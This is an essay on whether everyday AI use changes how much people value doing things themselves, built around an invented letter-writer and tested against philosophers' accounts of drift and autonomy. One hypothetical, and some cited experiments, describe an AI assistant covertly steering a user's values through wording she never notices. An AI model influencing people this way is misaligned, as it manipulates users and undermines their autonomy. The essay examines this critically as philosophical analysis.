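# Habituation to AI and the value people place on unassisted human experience

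## What the question means and what would count as an answer

Habituation to AI is the process by which people become used to artificial intelligence (AI) systems doing, or helping to do, things they once did themselves, such as writing a letter, finding the way or talking over a worry. Philosophers, psychologists and social critics have begun to ask whether this changes how much people value unassisted experience, which means doing, making, deciding or relating without AI carrying out or mediating a substantial part of it. Many people think some unassisted experiences are worth having for their own sake. Regular use of AI might gradually weaken that view without the person ever considering the matter, a change called drift. People might also change their minds for reasons they have weighed and could state, which is called reasoned value change.

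Suppose a woman has always written her own condolence letters. Each one takes her an evening, most of it spent trying to remember something about the dead person that the family would be glad to read. One winter, four people she knows die within six weeks, and she lets an AI assistant draft a few of the letters. The drafts are good, and the families thank her. Two years later, a friend mentions that she used to write the letters herself, and the woman no longer sees why that mattered. We can't tell from this story alone whether she has lost something or learned something.

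The woman is invented, but real people do find themselves where her story starts. In *On Writing A Condolence Letter*, Hale (2025) describes struggling to write such a letter, finding that an old one she had dug out as a model was closer to grief counselling, and turning to a chatbot. She admits that she wanted it to produce clichés, to confirm her prejudice against AI. The wish is understandable, because a bad draft would have let her reject the chatbot without having to ask whether her objection was ever about quality.

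### What people value in doing things unassisted

Writers on the subject find at least four kinds of worth in unassisted experience, and a condolence letter can have all of them.

The most familiar kind of unassisted experience is achievement through effort. Boyd gives the example of orienteering competitors in *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of a Council on AI Ethics that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, set up in 2026. The competitors cross unfamiliar forests and mountains with a compass and a paper map, and they have a quiet confidence that comes from holding the route in their own heads. Boyd adds that the map and compass would have looked like shortcuts to our ancestors, so what counts as "unassisted" has changed before.

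Contact with another person is a different good, and its value may have little to do with effort. In *How AI Will Change Us*, Nait El Barj, a researcher at OpenAI, describes a friend, Julia, whose own close friend had lost an eight-year-old daughter in a flood. Julia cooked for the mother, sat with her, and washed the girl's stuffed rabbit. Julia also talked to ChatGPT at three in the morning, and it helped. Nait El Barj does not belittle that help, but argues that the chatbot could interpret Julia's grief, whereas Julia took part in her friend's.

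Attention can matter even when the two people never meet. A commentary from the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, gives the example of someone who has an AI fill in a sympathy card. The sender has thought of the bereaved "just enough to delegate the task to a machine", and the recipient cannot tell that this happened.

The remaining good is independence, meaning that a person's judgment is their own. A speaker at the University of Oxford (2026) observed that people become more productive the higher up the chain of judgment they bring in AI, and asked at what point the judgment stops being theirs. He called the result "autocomplete for life". Boyd describes the poet Meghan O'Rourke, who used ChatGPT to cope with the effects of chronic illness. She felt at first that it restored her agency, but later felt as though a ghost had taken over her writing. AI can also increase independence. Boyd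 cites Hannah Alice Simon, a blind student who can now get meals, do mathematics and find out what is in front of her without waiting for someone's kindness. She gained independence from other people, not independence of judgment, and a person can gain one while losing the other.

It matters which person did the work, not only that a human did it. The Prindle Institute (2023) illustrates this with a teenager whose mother writes his apology for him. The apology has a human author but is still no good. If the letter-writer's old view was of this kind, she valued doing the writing herself, and a cousin with a gift for prose would have been no better than the assistant.

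### Five things that can change

A person who starts using AI can change in behaviour, skill, beliefs about what AI can do, preferences, and values. People often mistake evidence of one change for evidence of another, but the letter-writer can change in each of these ways without changing in the next.

A person's behaviour changes the first time she sends a letter drafted by AI, but her skill at writing letters may be just as good a week later.

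After two years out of practice she probably does write worse and take longer to find an opening, but that is not evidence of any change in her beliefs. She may still think the assistant is competent, as she did at the start. Losing the skill also doesn't mean that she has lost anything she cares about. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, treat the erosion of skill and unnoticed changes in values as separate threats, and they are not very worried about some losses of skill. They think a coder who can no longer program as well alone may have no cause for complaint if coder and assistant together do better than the coder used to.

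Now suppose she had expected clichés and the draft has none. Her belief about the assistant changes, but she keeps writing her own letters because she never thought quality was the point. Such beliefs can change quickly. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), people discussed an emotional experience by text message for five minutes with either a chatbot or a stranger. Some had asked for a human but got the chatbot. Afterward, they rated its emotional support about as highly as those who had chosen a chatbot rated it beforehand.

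A preference is a ranking of one option over another, while a value is a lasting view of what is worth having or doing, by which a person judges particular wants. A preference can change while the value behind it stays the same. With a new job and a sick father, the letter-writer now picks the assistant every time. She still thinks the letters she wrote herself were worth more, is a little ashamed of the others, and would clear an evening to write to her oldest friend herself if that friend were widowed. If she had lost the value too, she would feel no shame and would let the assistant draft even that letter.

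A person could also stop valuing unassisted writing without changing what she does. She might write every letter by hand for another ten years, because her friends expect it or because she always has, and see no point in doing so. So a count of how many people use AI for personal letters could badly overstate the loss of this value, or miss it.

### Two accounts of the same two years

The worry about drift is a prediction about what will come to seem normal. Boyd describes a sermon that an AI wrote for a busy pastor and a paid AI companion that asks for more money, and remarks that readers in 2026 may find such things distasteful or exciting but cannot yet find them banal. Boyd expects that more and more people will "shrug off these changes without wondering what they signify". The argument starts from the premise that people are what they repeatedly do. On any given evening there is good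 reason to use AI, because one is tired, the draft is quick, and using it seems harmless. The harm becomes visible only when one looks back over hundreds of such evenings, and by then the habit is second nature and hard to notice. *Offloading Ourselves* adds that new uses of AI fit so easily into a life already full of digital tools that people hardly know what to do with their unease except wait for it to fade.

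*Preserving the Meaning in an Age of Algorithms and AI* similarly warns that when new tools alter habits, people may forget values they never put into words, often without noticing. Nait El Barj writes of having a listener who offers no friction, "Over time, this feeling will change us." But she also suggests that the more optimised the world becomes, the more people may prize what is not, such as the meal that takes too long or the friend who calls at a bad moment. If she is right, heavy use of AI could lead people to value unassisted experience more.

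The drift hypothesis predicts that people who have drifted will mostly be content, so their contentment is not evidence against it. Contentment alone is not evidence for it either, because the rival account also predicts contented users.

On that account, people find out that AI is good at something and sensibly change their minds. The letter-writer noticed that the families were comforted. She concluded that they needed a kind letter that arrived promptly, and that her evening was better spent visiting them. She may have since forgotten this reasoning, as people forget why they gave up many of their old opinions. Printed sympathy cards are an encouraging precedent for her. Everyday Sociology Blog's *When Is Emotion "Real"?* (2026) reports that companies were mass-producing greeting cards by the late nineteenth century, that the cards may once have felt artificial, and that hardly anyone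 now discounts a sympathy card because a stranger wrote the verse. But this history fits Boyd's prediction just as well, because it shows that the practice became normal without showing whether people thought about it along the way.

Sensible revision can mean two things. If the letter-writer preferred her own letters only because she assumed a machine would write bad ones, she has corrected a belief and her preference has changed with it, but her values have not changed. If she thought the writing was worthwhile in itself and argued herself out of that view, she has changed a value for reasons.

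Survey evidence suggests that correcting people's beliefs about AI would account for much of any change in their attitudes. Simon Friis and James Riley asked 2,357 US adults about automating a wide range of occupations, first with current AI and then with an imagined AI that does the job better than people and more cheaply. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58%. Most of the resistance was about performance, but respondents rejected AI for clergy, childcare workers and therapists however good it was. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* likewise reports that opponents of AI are a minority, but that most of them say they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. These answers help separate objections of principle from doubts about capability. They are weak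 evidence on drift, because someone who says today that no benefit would change her mind can't tell us how two years of use would affect her view.

### What evidence of drift would have to establish

To show that AI has reduced the value people place on unassisted experience, one piece of evidence, or several together, would have to meet five conditions.

1. A value changed. Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, define such a change as one in the importance a person gives to a value, which appears in how she rates or ranks it on a questionnaire. That is workable, but the usual questionnaires cover broad values such as achievement, security and tradition, and doing things without a machine is not on the list. The word "drift" also needs watching. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) applies it to gradual,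 often unnoticed changes in beliefs, confidence and patterns of decision, all of which could happen to someone whose values stayed where they were.

2. AI use caused the change. The letter-writer is two years older and has been to more funerals, and her friends have started using assistants too. There is also a problem of selection: people who never cared much about writing letters will be among the first to hand them over.

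3. The change did not run through reasons that the person weighed. This is probably the hardest condition to check. That she can give no reason now does not show that she never had one. She may not have had reasons for the old view either: Bardi and Goodwin draw on research suggesting that people often hold values as truisms, without having thought about them in any depth. And if she does produce a reason, she may have thought of it afterwards. Philosophers have proposed tests for such cases, among them whether she could become aware of the shift at all.

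4. The change lasted. Bardi and Goodwin expect most shifts after a single event to be temporary, because the older and more central values reassert themselves. A lasting change usually takes repeated pushes in the same direction.

5. The change concerns unassisted experience in particular. A user might pick up a chatbot's politics, or come to rank her own goals above other people's, and either could matter a great deal without touching her view of doing things for herself. Likewise, if the letter-writer has simply stopped caring about the bereaved, she will care less about the letters whoever writes them.

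Only the condition about reasons separates drift from sensible revision, because someone who revised a value because of what she learned from using AI would meet all the other conditions.

No single kind of study covers all five. Experiments with a single AI session provide strong evidence about cause, because researchers can assign people at random, but weak evidence about duration. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports that one session briefly shifted people's value priorities, although the AI never named a value. The design cannot separate the effect of the exchange itself from that of the extra time and reflection that came with it, and if reflection caused the shift, people may have changed their priorities for reasons after all. Month-long trials provide some evidence about duration. Shi and colleagues found that over 28 days of daily conversation with ChatGPT, participants'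 stated preferences about whom to talk to on personal matters moved towards AI. But they did not track whom participants turned to in their own lives, and they measured a preference rather than a value. Experiments on effort and on human-made work can show what people prize now, and how far it depends on knowing that a person did the work, but they provide little evidence about how that changes with years of use.

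Earlier technologies, such as satellite navigation, have been in use long enough for researchers to study their effects over many years. But researchers have mostly measured people's behaviour and skill rather than what they value, and applying findings about navigation devices to chatbots is an argument by analogy. Repeated surveys can detect a shift in a whole population but can seldom identify its cause. Bardi and Goodwin point out that when surveys compare age groups instead of following the same people, a difference between generations can be mistaken for a change that comes with age.

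Records of real use are valuable because nobody staged them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs in actual conversations that an AI has distorted a user's values. It even has a rule for the condition about reasons, which does not count "genuine moral learning" as distortion. In such learning, a user reflects on the AI's view, takes it in thoughtfully and feels that it represents her own values. Applying the rule requires a user who talks about her values, but the letter-writer's record would contain only a few requests for condolence letters, some corrections to names and dates, and perhaps a thank-you.

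## How philosophers separate reasoned value change from drift

Philosophers disagree about which facts matter in deciding whether the letter-writer drifted, so even a complete record of her two years, including every passing thought, might not settle the question. Some of their tests concern how the change came about, and others concern what the person would think of it now.

Three versions of her story illustrate the disagreement. In the first, she reasoned her way to a new view. After the second batch of letters, she asked herself why she had minded, decided that the long evenings had mostly let her feel she was doing something, and concluded that writing the letter herself had no worth of its own. In the second, she never thought about the matter. She used the assistant on one tired evening and then on another, and her slight discomfort faded. In the third, the assistant steered her by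 adding a line to each draft about leaving her free for what really matters. She never noticed the line, but she came to think the writing did not matter. In all three versions, she ends up with the same view and is equally content with it.

### Changes that happen behind a person's back

A fox in La Fontaine's fable can't reach some grapes, so he declares them too green to eat. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fox to introduce adaptive preferences, which change to fit the available options without the person deciding to change them. *Sour grapes* (2016), the online edition of a chapter from his 1983 book, uses the example to criticize utilitarianism. If the satisfaction of wants is all that counts, keeping the fox from the grapes is no loss to him, since he thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced he won't get any, so his preference can hardly justify keeping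 them from him.

Elster contrasted the fox with someone who sees that her options are limited and deliberately shapes her wants to suit them, which he called character planning. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, found three ways of drawing this line in Elster's book and thought that none of them worked as it stood. The first is that adaptation is a purely causal process, but deliberate planning has causes too. The second is that adaptation happens "behind the back" of the person, whereas planning is conscious. This test is too strict, because hardly anyone consciously decides to be hungry, and it would therefore count ordinary hunger as a threat to autonomy. The third is that a person's preferences about her own preferences shape the planned kind, while mere drives shape the adaptive kind. This proposal depends on Harry Frankfurt's theory of endorsement, which also faces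 a hard counterexample.

Elster also described two symptoms of adaptation. People tend to give up more than their circumstances require, and they usually disparage what is out of reach, whereas planning involves valuing more highly what is within reach. A letter-writer who now says her old letters were never any good sounds like the fox, unlike one who says they were good and that visiting the family is good too. But someone could also reach a harsh view of her old letters through reasoning, so these symptoms are only weak evidence.

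The fable fits the letter-writer only loosely. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, Elster had in mind a reaction to the discomfort of wanting something one cannot have, but the letter-writer could still write the next letter herself. After two years, though, she is out of practice and may be unable to write a good one. If she then stops valuing the writing because she can no longer do it well, she is in the fox's position.

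To keep what he thinks is right in Elster's account, Colburn replaces "unconscious" with "covert". An influence on someone's values is covert if it can explain them only while it stays hidden from her. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single frames of ice cream during a film and the audience comes out wanting some. A viewer who learns about the frames may still want ice cream, but she will then either have her own reasons for wanting it or regard the desire as an unwelcome craving. Either way, the frames alone don't explain a desire that she sincerely holds. Likewise, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he knows that he believes it only because they are out of reach.

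This is awkward for anyone worried about habit, because getting used to something does not have to stay hidden to work. People get used to cold water, or to living alone, while knowing that it is happening. So the woman who slid may have been under no covert influence, only an influence she happened not to notice. She would fail Colburn's test if her present view rested on a belief she could not keep once she knew its history, for example that she had seen through the old letters. Otherwise she seems to pass. The woman whom the assistant steered does fail, provided the line about what really matters would have stopped working had she recognised how it was influencing her.

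### Large changes made in small steps

In *Opting*, an essay from the mid-1980s, the Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit described a kind of big decision that transforms a person's beliefs and desires and can't be taken back. Someone who opts knows when she decides that the decision will change her and that she can't reverse it. Afterward, she still judges how her life has gone against the option she turned down. A convert also knows that her life is about to change, but feels that she has no choice.

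A drifter knows that she is making decisions but never sees that they are big. She can tell only in retrospect how much the series of small steps determined. Ullmann-Margalit cites the psychologists Irving Janis and Leon Mann, who described people becoming locked into a career or a marriage without ever making a definite decision about it. She also contrasts two fictional characters, Effi Briest, who drifts into a brief affair with catastrophic consequences, and Anna Karenina, who seems to opt for hers.

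The woman who slid made a real decision each time she opened the assistant, and often a sensible one, since she was tired and the draft was fine. These were reasons to hand over that evening's letter, but not reasons to think that it doesn't matter who writes. A person can have a good reason for every step and still have no reason for the change of value that the steps produce. This is probably the most useful point in Ullmann-Margalit's account for the question about AI. Strictly, though, her definition covers only changes to a person's core that are hard to reverse, and a change of view about condolence letters may meet neither condition.

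Ullmann-Margalit herself supplies the hardest counterexample. People sometimes deliberately break a big decision into smaller steps. A couple live together before they marry, or an academic with an offer abroad goes first for a term and then for a year. She thinks this is a reasonable way to handle a choice that would otherwise be a leap. Suppose the letter-writer had used the assistant for one winter to find out whether she would miss writing. An onlooker would see the same small steps as in the slide. The difference is that she meant them as a trial and looked at the result.

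It is also unclear who should judge the result. A footnote to Ullmann-Margalit's later paper, *Big Decisions* (2006), describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they were parents. He had a child, became boring, and was happy. His earlier self did not want the preferences that his later self had and approved of. Ullmann-Margalit asks whether he chose rightly, and on behalf of which self anyone could answer. The letter-writer's case raises the same question, since her self of two years ago would have been dismayed by all three of her successors.

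### Reasons that a person does not have yet

A person may have no adequate reasons beforehand for a change that will alter the standards by which she judges it. The philosopher L. A. Paul made this argument about choices such as becoming a parent, at least given some common assumptions about rational decision (Oxford University Press, 2021). The argument threatens the distinction between reasoned change and drift, because if people could never have good reasons in advance for acquiring a new value, all the large changes in their values would look rather like drift.

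In her book *Aspiration*, Agnes Callard argues that a person can work towards a value she does not yet grasp. Someone may take a course in classical music because she wants to come to love it, while knowing that she can't yet say what there is to love. Her reasons are incomplete, and she expects to understand them better as she goes on. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, calls such aims proleptic, meaning roughly that they anticipate a value the person has yet to acquire. He notes that Callard also requires the process to start from a desire to become the kind of person who has the value.

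So the letter-writer did not need a full argument at the start to avoid drift. She might have noticed that some of her friends simply turned up at a grieving family's door and seemed to understand something she didn't. If she handed over the letters to make room for becoming more like them, she was aspiring, even though she could not have said what they understood.

But not all reasoned change is aspiration. The woman who argued herself out of her old view was not trying to acquire a value, and her change was as reasoned as any. Nguyen's experience of rock climbing is a harder case. He started with the usual goal of climbing harder and harder routes, and it made him miserable. He then began to look for elegant climbs that he could do with control, which left him restored and happy. Nguyen explains this with Elijah Millgram's idea of practical induction, in which a person tries out a goal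 and treats interest or boredom as evidence of whether it suits them. It would be odd to call his change drift, even though he needn't have started out wanting to become a different kind of climber.

The woman who slid tried the assistant and felt better, but what she felt was mostly relief at having the evening free. She would have felt that relief whether or not the writing was worth doing. For her experience to count as evidence about the value, she would also have had to attend to something else, such as whether she still thought about the dead as much as she used to.

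Her present judgment may also be less informed than her old one. Nguyen cites the philosopher Tal Brewer's point that novices often can't see what is good about an activity until they have spent a long time immersed in it. It seems possible to lose this understanding after time away from the activity. Someone who has not written a letter for two years may fail to see the point of writing one for the same reason that a beginner does.

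### Endorsement and its history

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) introduced a model in which people have desires about their own desires. In the theory of autonomy that grew out of it, a desire is properly a person's own if she endorses it at this higher level. If a letter-writer keeps choosing to use an AI assistant but is ashamed of it, her desire to use it would fail this test, because she wishes she wanted something else.

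But all three women pass it, since none is ashamed and each is content to be someone who doesn't care who writes. Frankfurt's test compares a person's desires with one another at a single time, so it can't detect a change that has altered both levels together. The same is true of some accounts of authenticity. Karlan, in *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, adopts a definition on which a person acts authentically when she acts on ideals she sincerely and reflectively accepts at the time. By that standard, the letter-writer may well have been inauthentic during the first winter, when she let the assistant draft letters she thought she ought to write herself. Once she stopped thinking so, the conflict was gone, no matter how her view had changed.

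The best-known counterexample to the endorsement test is Marilyn Friedman's, which Colburn discusses. A woman has grown up believing she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. The endorsement test gives her wish to be obedient authority over her reluctance, but most people's intuition is that the reluctance is more truly hers. Appealing to a still higher-order desire doesn't help, because indoctrination can produce those too, as Hyun argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* (1999). A different difficulty, raised in *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), is that people can accurately recognise traits as their own while wishing those traits were different. A letter-writer might be sorry that she no longer cares about the letters and still be right that the indifference is hers.

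Gerald Dworkin, who developed a similar theory, therefore added the condition that nothing may influence a person's identification with her desires in ways that make the process "in some way alien to the individual" (quoted in Vice, 1999, *Personal Autonomy*). Dworkin admitted that he had no general account of which influences do this. John Christman tried to supply one by looking at the desire's history. His first condition, as Mele (1993) reports it in *History and Personal Autonomy*, is that the person did not resist the desire's development while attending to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. Further conditions exclude cases in which she fails to resist because something has impaired her capacity to reflect.

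Quante (2012), in *Autonomous by default*, traces how Christman's theory grew out of Frankfurt's and Dworkin's, and examines the role it came to give to "non-alienation". The test is whether a person would feel alienated from a value if she reflected on how she came to hold it. Suppose each of the three women could read a full diary of her two years. The one who argued would recognise her own reasoning. The one whom the assistant steered would find the same line at the end of every draft, and might well be angry. The one who drifted would find a series of tired evenings, and might be appalled or indifferent.

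The two wordings can give different verdicts on the same person. The woman who slid might have resisted if she had seen in the first winter where she was heading, in which case she fails the earlier test. If she doesn't mind the change now, she passes the later one. The earlier wording has the advantage of relying on her judgment before the change affected it, but it gives a strange result in other cases. Suppose a man who grew up despising people of another religion lives next door to some of them for twenty years, and his contempt fades without his ever thinking about it. He would have fought the change had he noticed it at the start, so on the earlier wording he is not autonomous in his new friendliness, which seems wrong. The later wording gives a better answer about him, but only because it judges the change by his present values, which is also why it lets a contented drifter pass. It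 may be impossible to avoid both results without saying something about which values are worth having.

In *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*, Christman considers another objection, that a theory built on self-reflection appears to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. The diary reduces this problem for the letter-writer, and researchers could approximate a diary by showing people records of their own AI use. They would still have to rely on people's guesses about why they had changed. The original theory also focused on desires, which Christman conceded was too narrow a focus in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993).

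### Values that come ready-made

Nguyen writes about what happens when something outside a person gives her a simpler value than the one she had. He begins with two friends of a relative, John and Shelley, who wore Fitbits on a long European holiday. They wouldn't go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they hadn't met their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided steps mattered more than art or friendship.

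He calls this value capture, and it has three parts. A person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming. Her surroundings present her with an explicit version of some value, typically simplified or quantified. That version comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life without being modified. In a more recent interview, quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he names technologies as well as institutions as possible sources.

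An assistant could capture the letter-writer's values by scoring her drafts for warmth. Her old aim was to remember something about the dead person that the family would be glad to read, which is hard to pin down and different every time. The score is clear and immediate, and she might soon start sending letters once they score high enough. Nguyen also describes a less visible form, application capture, in which a person describes her values as before but lets the metric decide whether she has lived up to them. The letter-writer would still say that a good letter shows attention to the dead, but she would count a letter as attentive because it scored nine out of ten. A questionnaire about her values would probably miss this, because her answers would be the same as before.

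Capture and drift overlap but are not the same. The woman who slid has not undergone capture, because nothing replaced the value she lost. Capture can also be deliberate. Many people buy a Fitbit because they know the step count will motivate them, and Nguyen counts this as capture even when the person is fully informed and consents. Deliberate capture is the hardest counterexample to using capture as a test of drift. If the woman who argued had concluded that the only thing that matters is to send something kind within a week, a rule she found in an etiquette guide and never adjusted, her change would be both reasoned and a case of capture.

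Nguyen's main complaint about value capture is that ready-made values fit a person badly, because she has not adjusted them in light of her own experience. He does not offer capture as a test of whether someone has reasoned. He is undecided about whether it also violates autonomy. An early version of his paper argued that it did, but he dropped that argument after reading feminist critics of idealised pictures of autonomy. He does not object to using a metric as a rough guide and checking it now and then against what one really cares about, but he suspects that many cases of capture begin this way. Many people have told him that they started wearing a Fitbit for their health or happiness and found years later that they had forgotten that goal.

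### How persuasion fits

None of this requires people to find their values unaided. A friend talked Nguyen into seeing what was thrilling about live jazz improvisation, and he then worked out for himself what he loved in the music. Dworkin wanted to distinguish influences that improve a person's capacity to reflect from those that subvert it, such as hypnotic suggestion, though the line between them is hard to draw.

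Colburn's notion of covert influence suggests a workable rule, which is to ask whether the influence would still affect someone who knew about it. Suppose the assistant tells the letter-writer that bereaved families remember who visited and forget who wrote. She can ask whether that is true, and whether being remembered was ever the point. Knowing that the assistant is trying to change her mind does not weaken the argument. If she weighs it and gives up her old view, she has changed a value for reasons.

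Framing works differently when the letter-writer doesn't notice it. Colburn repeats Crisp's example of advertisements for Pongo Peach cosmetics, which, in Crisp's view, link the cosmetics to an unconscious desire for adventure. An advertisement that openly told adventurous people to buy the cosmetics would be laughable. The line about what really matters may influence the letter-writer in a similar way. Once she notices it, however, it becomes a claim that something else matters more than the writing, and she can agree or disagree. The same line can therefore be part of drift before she notices it and part of an argument afterwards. Experiments are needed to find out how often AI systems influence people without their noticing.

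Chatbots make it harder to tell reasoned change from drift. Karlan contrasts a book, whose argument a reader can follow and weigh, with a deep-learning system that returns a recommendation nobody can check independently. A chatbot is somewhere between the two. The letter-writer can weigh the reasons it gives, but she has no good way to find out why it gave those reasons and not others. She might weigh every argument carefully and still have seen only one side's arguments. Her change would then be reasoned, given the arguments she saw, but she would have less cause to trust it.

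### The three letter-writers compared

The tests give the most conflicting results for the woman who slid, the kind of person critics of AI habits usually have in mind. Elster's idea of change behind a person's back and Ullmann-Margalit's account of drifting both count against her. She passes Frankfurt's test and probably Colburn's, while whether she passes Christman's depends on how she would react to her own history. Even if a study showed that regular AI use had worn a value away through habit alone, philosophers who accepted the finding could still disagree about whether the users' new values were their own. If drift is any gradual change without weighed reasons, both the slide and the steering count as drift, but whether that makes the resulting value any worse is a separate dispute.

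| Test | She argued herself out of the value | She slid | The assistant steered her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elster: did the change happen behind her back? | No | Yes, but it is sour grapes only if writing had moved out of her reach | Yes, with the same limit |
| Colburn: did the cause have to stay hidden from her? | No | Probably not, since habit can work in the open | Yes, if the line would have failed once she saw through it |
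| Ullmann-Margalit: did she make a large change without seeing its size? | No | Yes, if the change is large enough to count | Yes, with the same condition |
| Callard: was she working towards a value she wanted to acquire? | No, though her change was reasoned | No | No |
| Frankfurt: does she endorse the attitude she now has? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Christman: would she feel alienated from it if she saw its history? | No | Unclear | Probably |
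| Nguyen: did a ready-made value take over unadjusted? | Only if she adopted a rule as she found it | No, because nothing replaced the old value | Only if the assistant supplied an explicit standard, such as a score |

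## Whether values formed by habit are any worse

People who like to write their own letters often acquired that attachment through habit, just as someone who gets used to AI can lose it through habit. A parent may have made them write to thank an aunt after each birthday, and by adulthood it felt wrong to send a message that someone else had written. Few of them ever weighed the reasons for writing their own. If a value is worse for having formed without reasons, then the value that critics of AI want to protect may be no better than the one replacing it.

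### Learning values by habit

Aristotle thought people normally become good through habit. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he compares virtue to a craft. People learn to build by building, and they become just by doing just things. They understand why justice matters only later, if at all, and someone without the right habits will struggle to understand it. Boyd's worry about AI starts from the same premise, that people are what they repeatedly do. So a critic who shares that worry has to argue that the habit behind the new value is bad, not just that habit produced it. Aristotle would have accepted that habits can be bad, since he thought that building badly makes people bad builders.

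The American philosopher John Dewey gave reflection a larger role. According to *Understanding Technology-Induced Value Change* (van de Poel and Kudina, 2022), he used the word "value" for an immediate liking, for the result of asking whether one ought to like something, and for a general idea such as fairness. An immediate liking just happens, and nobody can argue with it. But Dewey wrote, "The fact that something is desired only raises the question of its desirability". General ideas build up as people carry their judgments from one situation to similar ones. Dewey treated these ideas as hypotheses that people test each time they rely on them.

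The testing starts with what Dewey called an indeterminate situation, which unsettles a person before she can say what the problem is. She tries out the values she already has, reinterprets them to fit the case, acts, and sees whether the unease has gone. In van de Poel and Kudina's example, Jane is very hungry and has four slices of bread to share with her brother Bob. She wants all four but feels that taking them would be unfair. She concludes that she may take three, because she is hungrier than Bob and, in his place, would have been satisfied with one.

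If Jane's conclusion applies only to the bread, van de Poel and Kudina call this value dynamism. If Jane and many others keep reaching similar conclusions, justice may come to mean sharing by need rather than equally, which they call value adaptation. Sometimes no existing value helps and people work out a new one, which is value emergence. People may also keep all their values but rank them differently. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, health and safety gained importance relative to privacy and economic welfare, and the shift later partly reversed.

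On this account, technology changes values mainly by putting people in situations that their old values don't handle well. Google Glass, a pair of goggles with a camera, made people rethink privacy. A teacher lost her job because an old photograph with alcohol bottles in it was still online. After enough similar cases, Europe introduced a right to be forgotten in 2014. Sustainability took longer to become a global concern, and did so only after the Brundtland report of 1987, though a German writer on forestry had coined the term in 1713.

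AI-drafted condolence letters could unsettle people in the same way. A family used to be able to infer from a thoughtful letter that someone had taken trouble over it, and soon they may not be able to. People might respond by attaching more importance to visiting, or to some new sign of care. Someone who insisted on the old view of letters would then be holding on to a hypothesis that no longer worked. Dewey would not have accepted the defense that writing the letter is worthwhile in itself. He thought every end was provisional, and that nobody can judge whether an end is desirable without considering what it takes to achieve it, which here includes the evening spent writing.

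This is a good defence of the woman who argued herself out of her old view, but a weak defence of the woman whose view changed through habit. Her slight discomfort on the first tired evening could have started an inquiry. She let it fade, and the assistant made that easy by producing a finished draft before she had begun to question what she was doing. Nobody else questioned it either. Bystanders complained about Google Glass because they could see someone wearing it, but a grieving family usually can't see that an assistant wrote the letter, so they don't raise the objection that might have started a collective inquiry. Dewey's theory supports changing values in response to technology only when people notice that something is bothering them and look into it.

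### Attachment to what is familiar

Even a person who has thought hard about unassisted experience may mostly be attached to what she is used to. Robert Nozick's experience machine is the usual thought experiment for showing that people care about more than how their lives feel. The machine would give a person any experiences she wanted while she floated in a tank, believing all of it to be real. Most people say they would refuse to plug in, and many philosophers have concluded that people want to do things, not merely to experience doing them.

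The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario by asking people whether they would want to leave such a machine if they had been in it all along. If people refused to plug in only because they love reality, nearly everyone should have wanted to leave, but many chose to stay. De Brigard took this as a sign that the usual refusal comes largely from a preference for the life one already has.

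In a similar reversal, a woman learns that her word processor has been composing the middle paragraph of every letter she has sent for ten years, though she had always thought she wrote those paragraphs herself. If she would leave the feature on, perhaps she dislikes AI assistants mainly because they are new.

But she might have other reasons to leave it on. Her friends liked those letters, and if she switched the feature off, she would have to admit something awkward to them. De Brigard's cases have the same complication, since someone who leaves the machine also leaves everyone she thinks she knows. A person can stay for people she loves without being biased towards the familiar. So the reversed cases weaken the argument from Nozick's machine, but they don't show that the attachment to reality is only habit.

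Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a more general check, the reversal test, for debates about enhancing human intelligence. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity, we ask whether it would be good to reduce it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she believes the present amount is about the best possible, and she should explain why. If she can't, she should suspect that she favours that amount because it is the current one.

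Few critics of AI-drafted condolence letters would say that people would be better off without the help they had in 2020, such as printed cards, etiquette guides and a sister to read over a draft. The rest have to explain why the right amount of help is roughly what was available just before chatbots arrived.

Some critics can justify limiting help with a letter without appealing to habit. Help varies in kind as well as amount, and there may be a point at which the letter stops being the sender's own. A sister who corrects a clumsy sentence leaves the remembering to the writer, whereas a full draft may not. Someone who values that remembering has a reason to stop at that point, and the reason would have been just as good in 1950. Critics do fail the test if their only reason is that people have always written letters this way, which is also false.

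The same suspicion applies to contented users of AI. After two years with an assistant, the letter-writer is used to having letters drafted by AI, and reluctance to go back may be no more than attachment to how things are. These arguments therefore make it harder to trust either woman's sense of what is normal, and they don't favour the new value over the old one.

### The dispute over unnoticed shifts

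Buijsman and colleagues started an exchange in the journal *Philosophy & Technology* with a more direct case against drift. They argue that an unnoticed change of value can undermine a person's autonomy. They concede that philosophers disagree about what makes a change authentic, so they propose only a minimum condition, that the person must be able in principle to become aware of it. They judge a change by whether it fits her practical identity, the central commitments through which she sees the world and decides what to do. If she can't become aware of the change, she can't tell whether it fits those commitments.

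Buijsman and colleagues then argue that AI systems can produce such changes. In one experiment they cite, people kept making a biased assistant's errors after they no longer had its help. In another, people's opinions shifted towards the slant of a writing assistant, which most of them had not noticed. To explain why such influence might last, they cite Kidd and Birhane's point that people consult these systems when they are curious and unsure, and that what they pick up then is hard to challenge later. They expect these small shifts to add up over many interactions, until a user holds values in tension with her core commitments.

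They also think this kind of damage is harder to undo than a loss of skill. A person can sometimes recover a skill just by no longer using AI. If her values have changed, she may not see that anything needs undoing, and if she does, she will have two conflicting sets of values.

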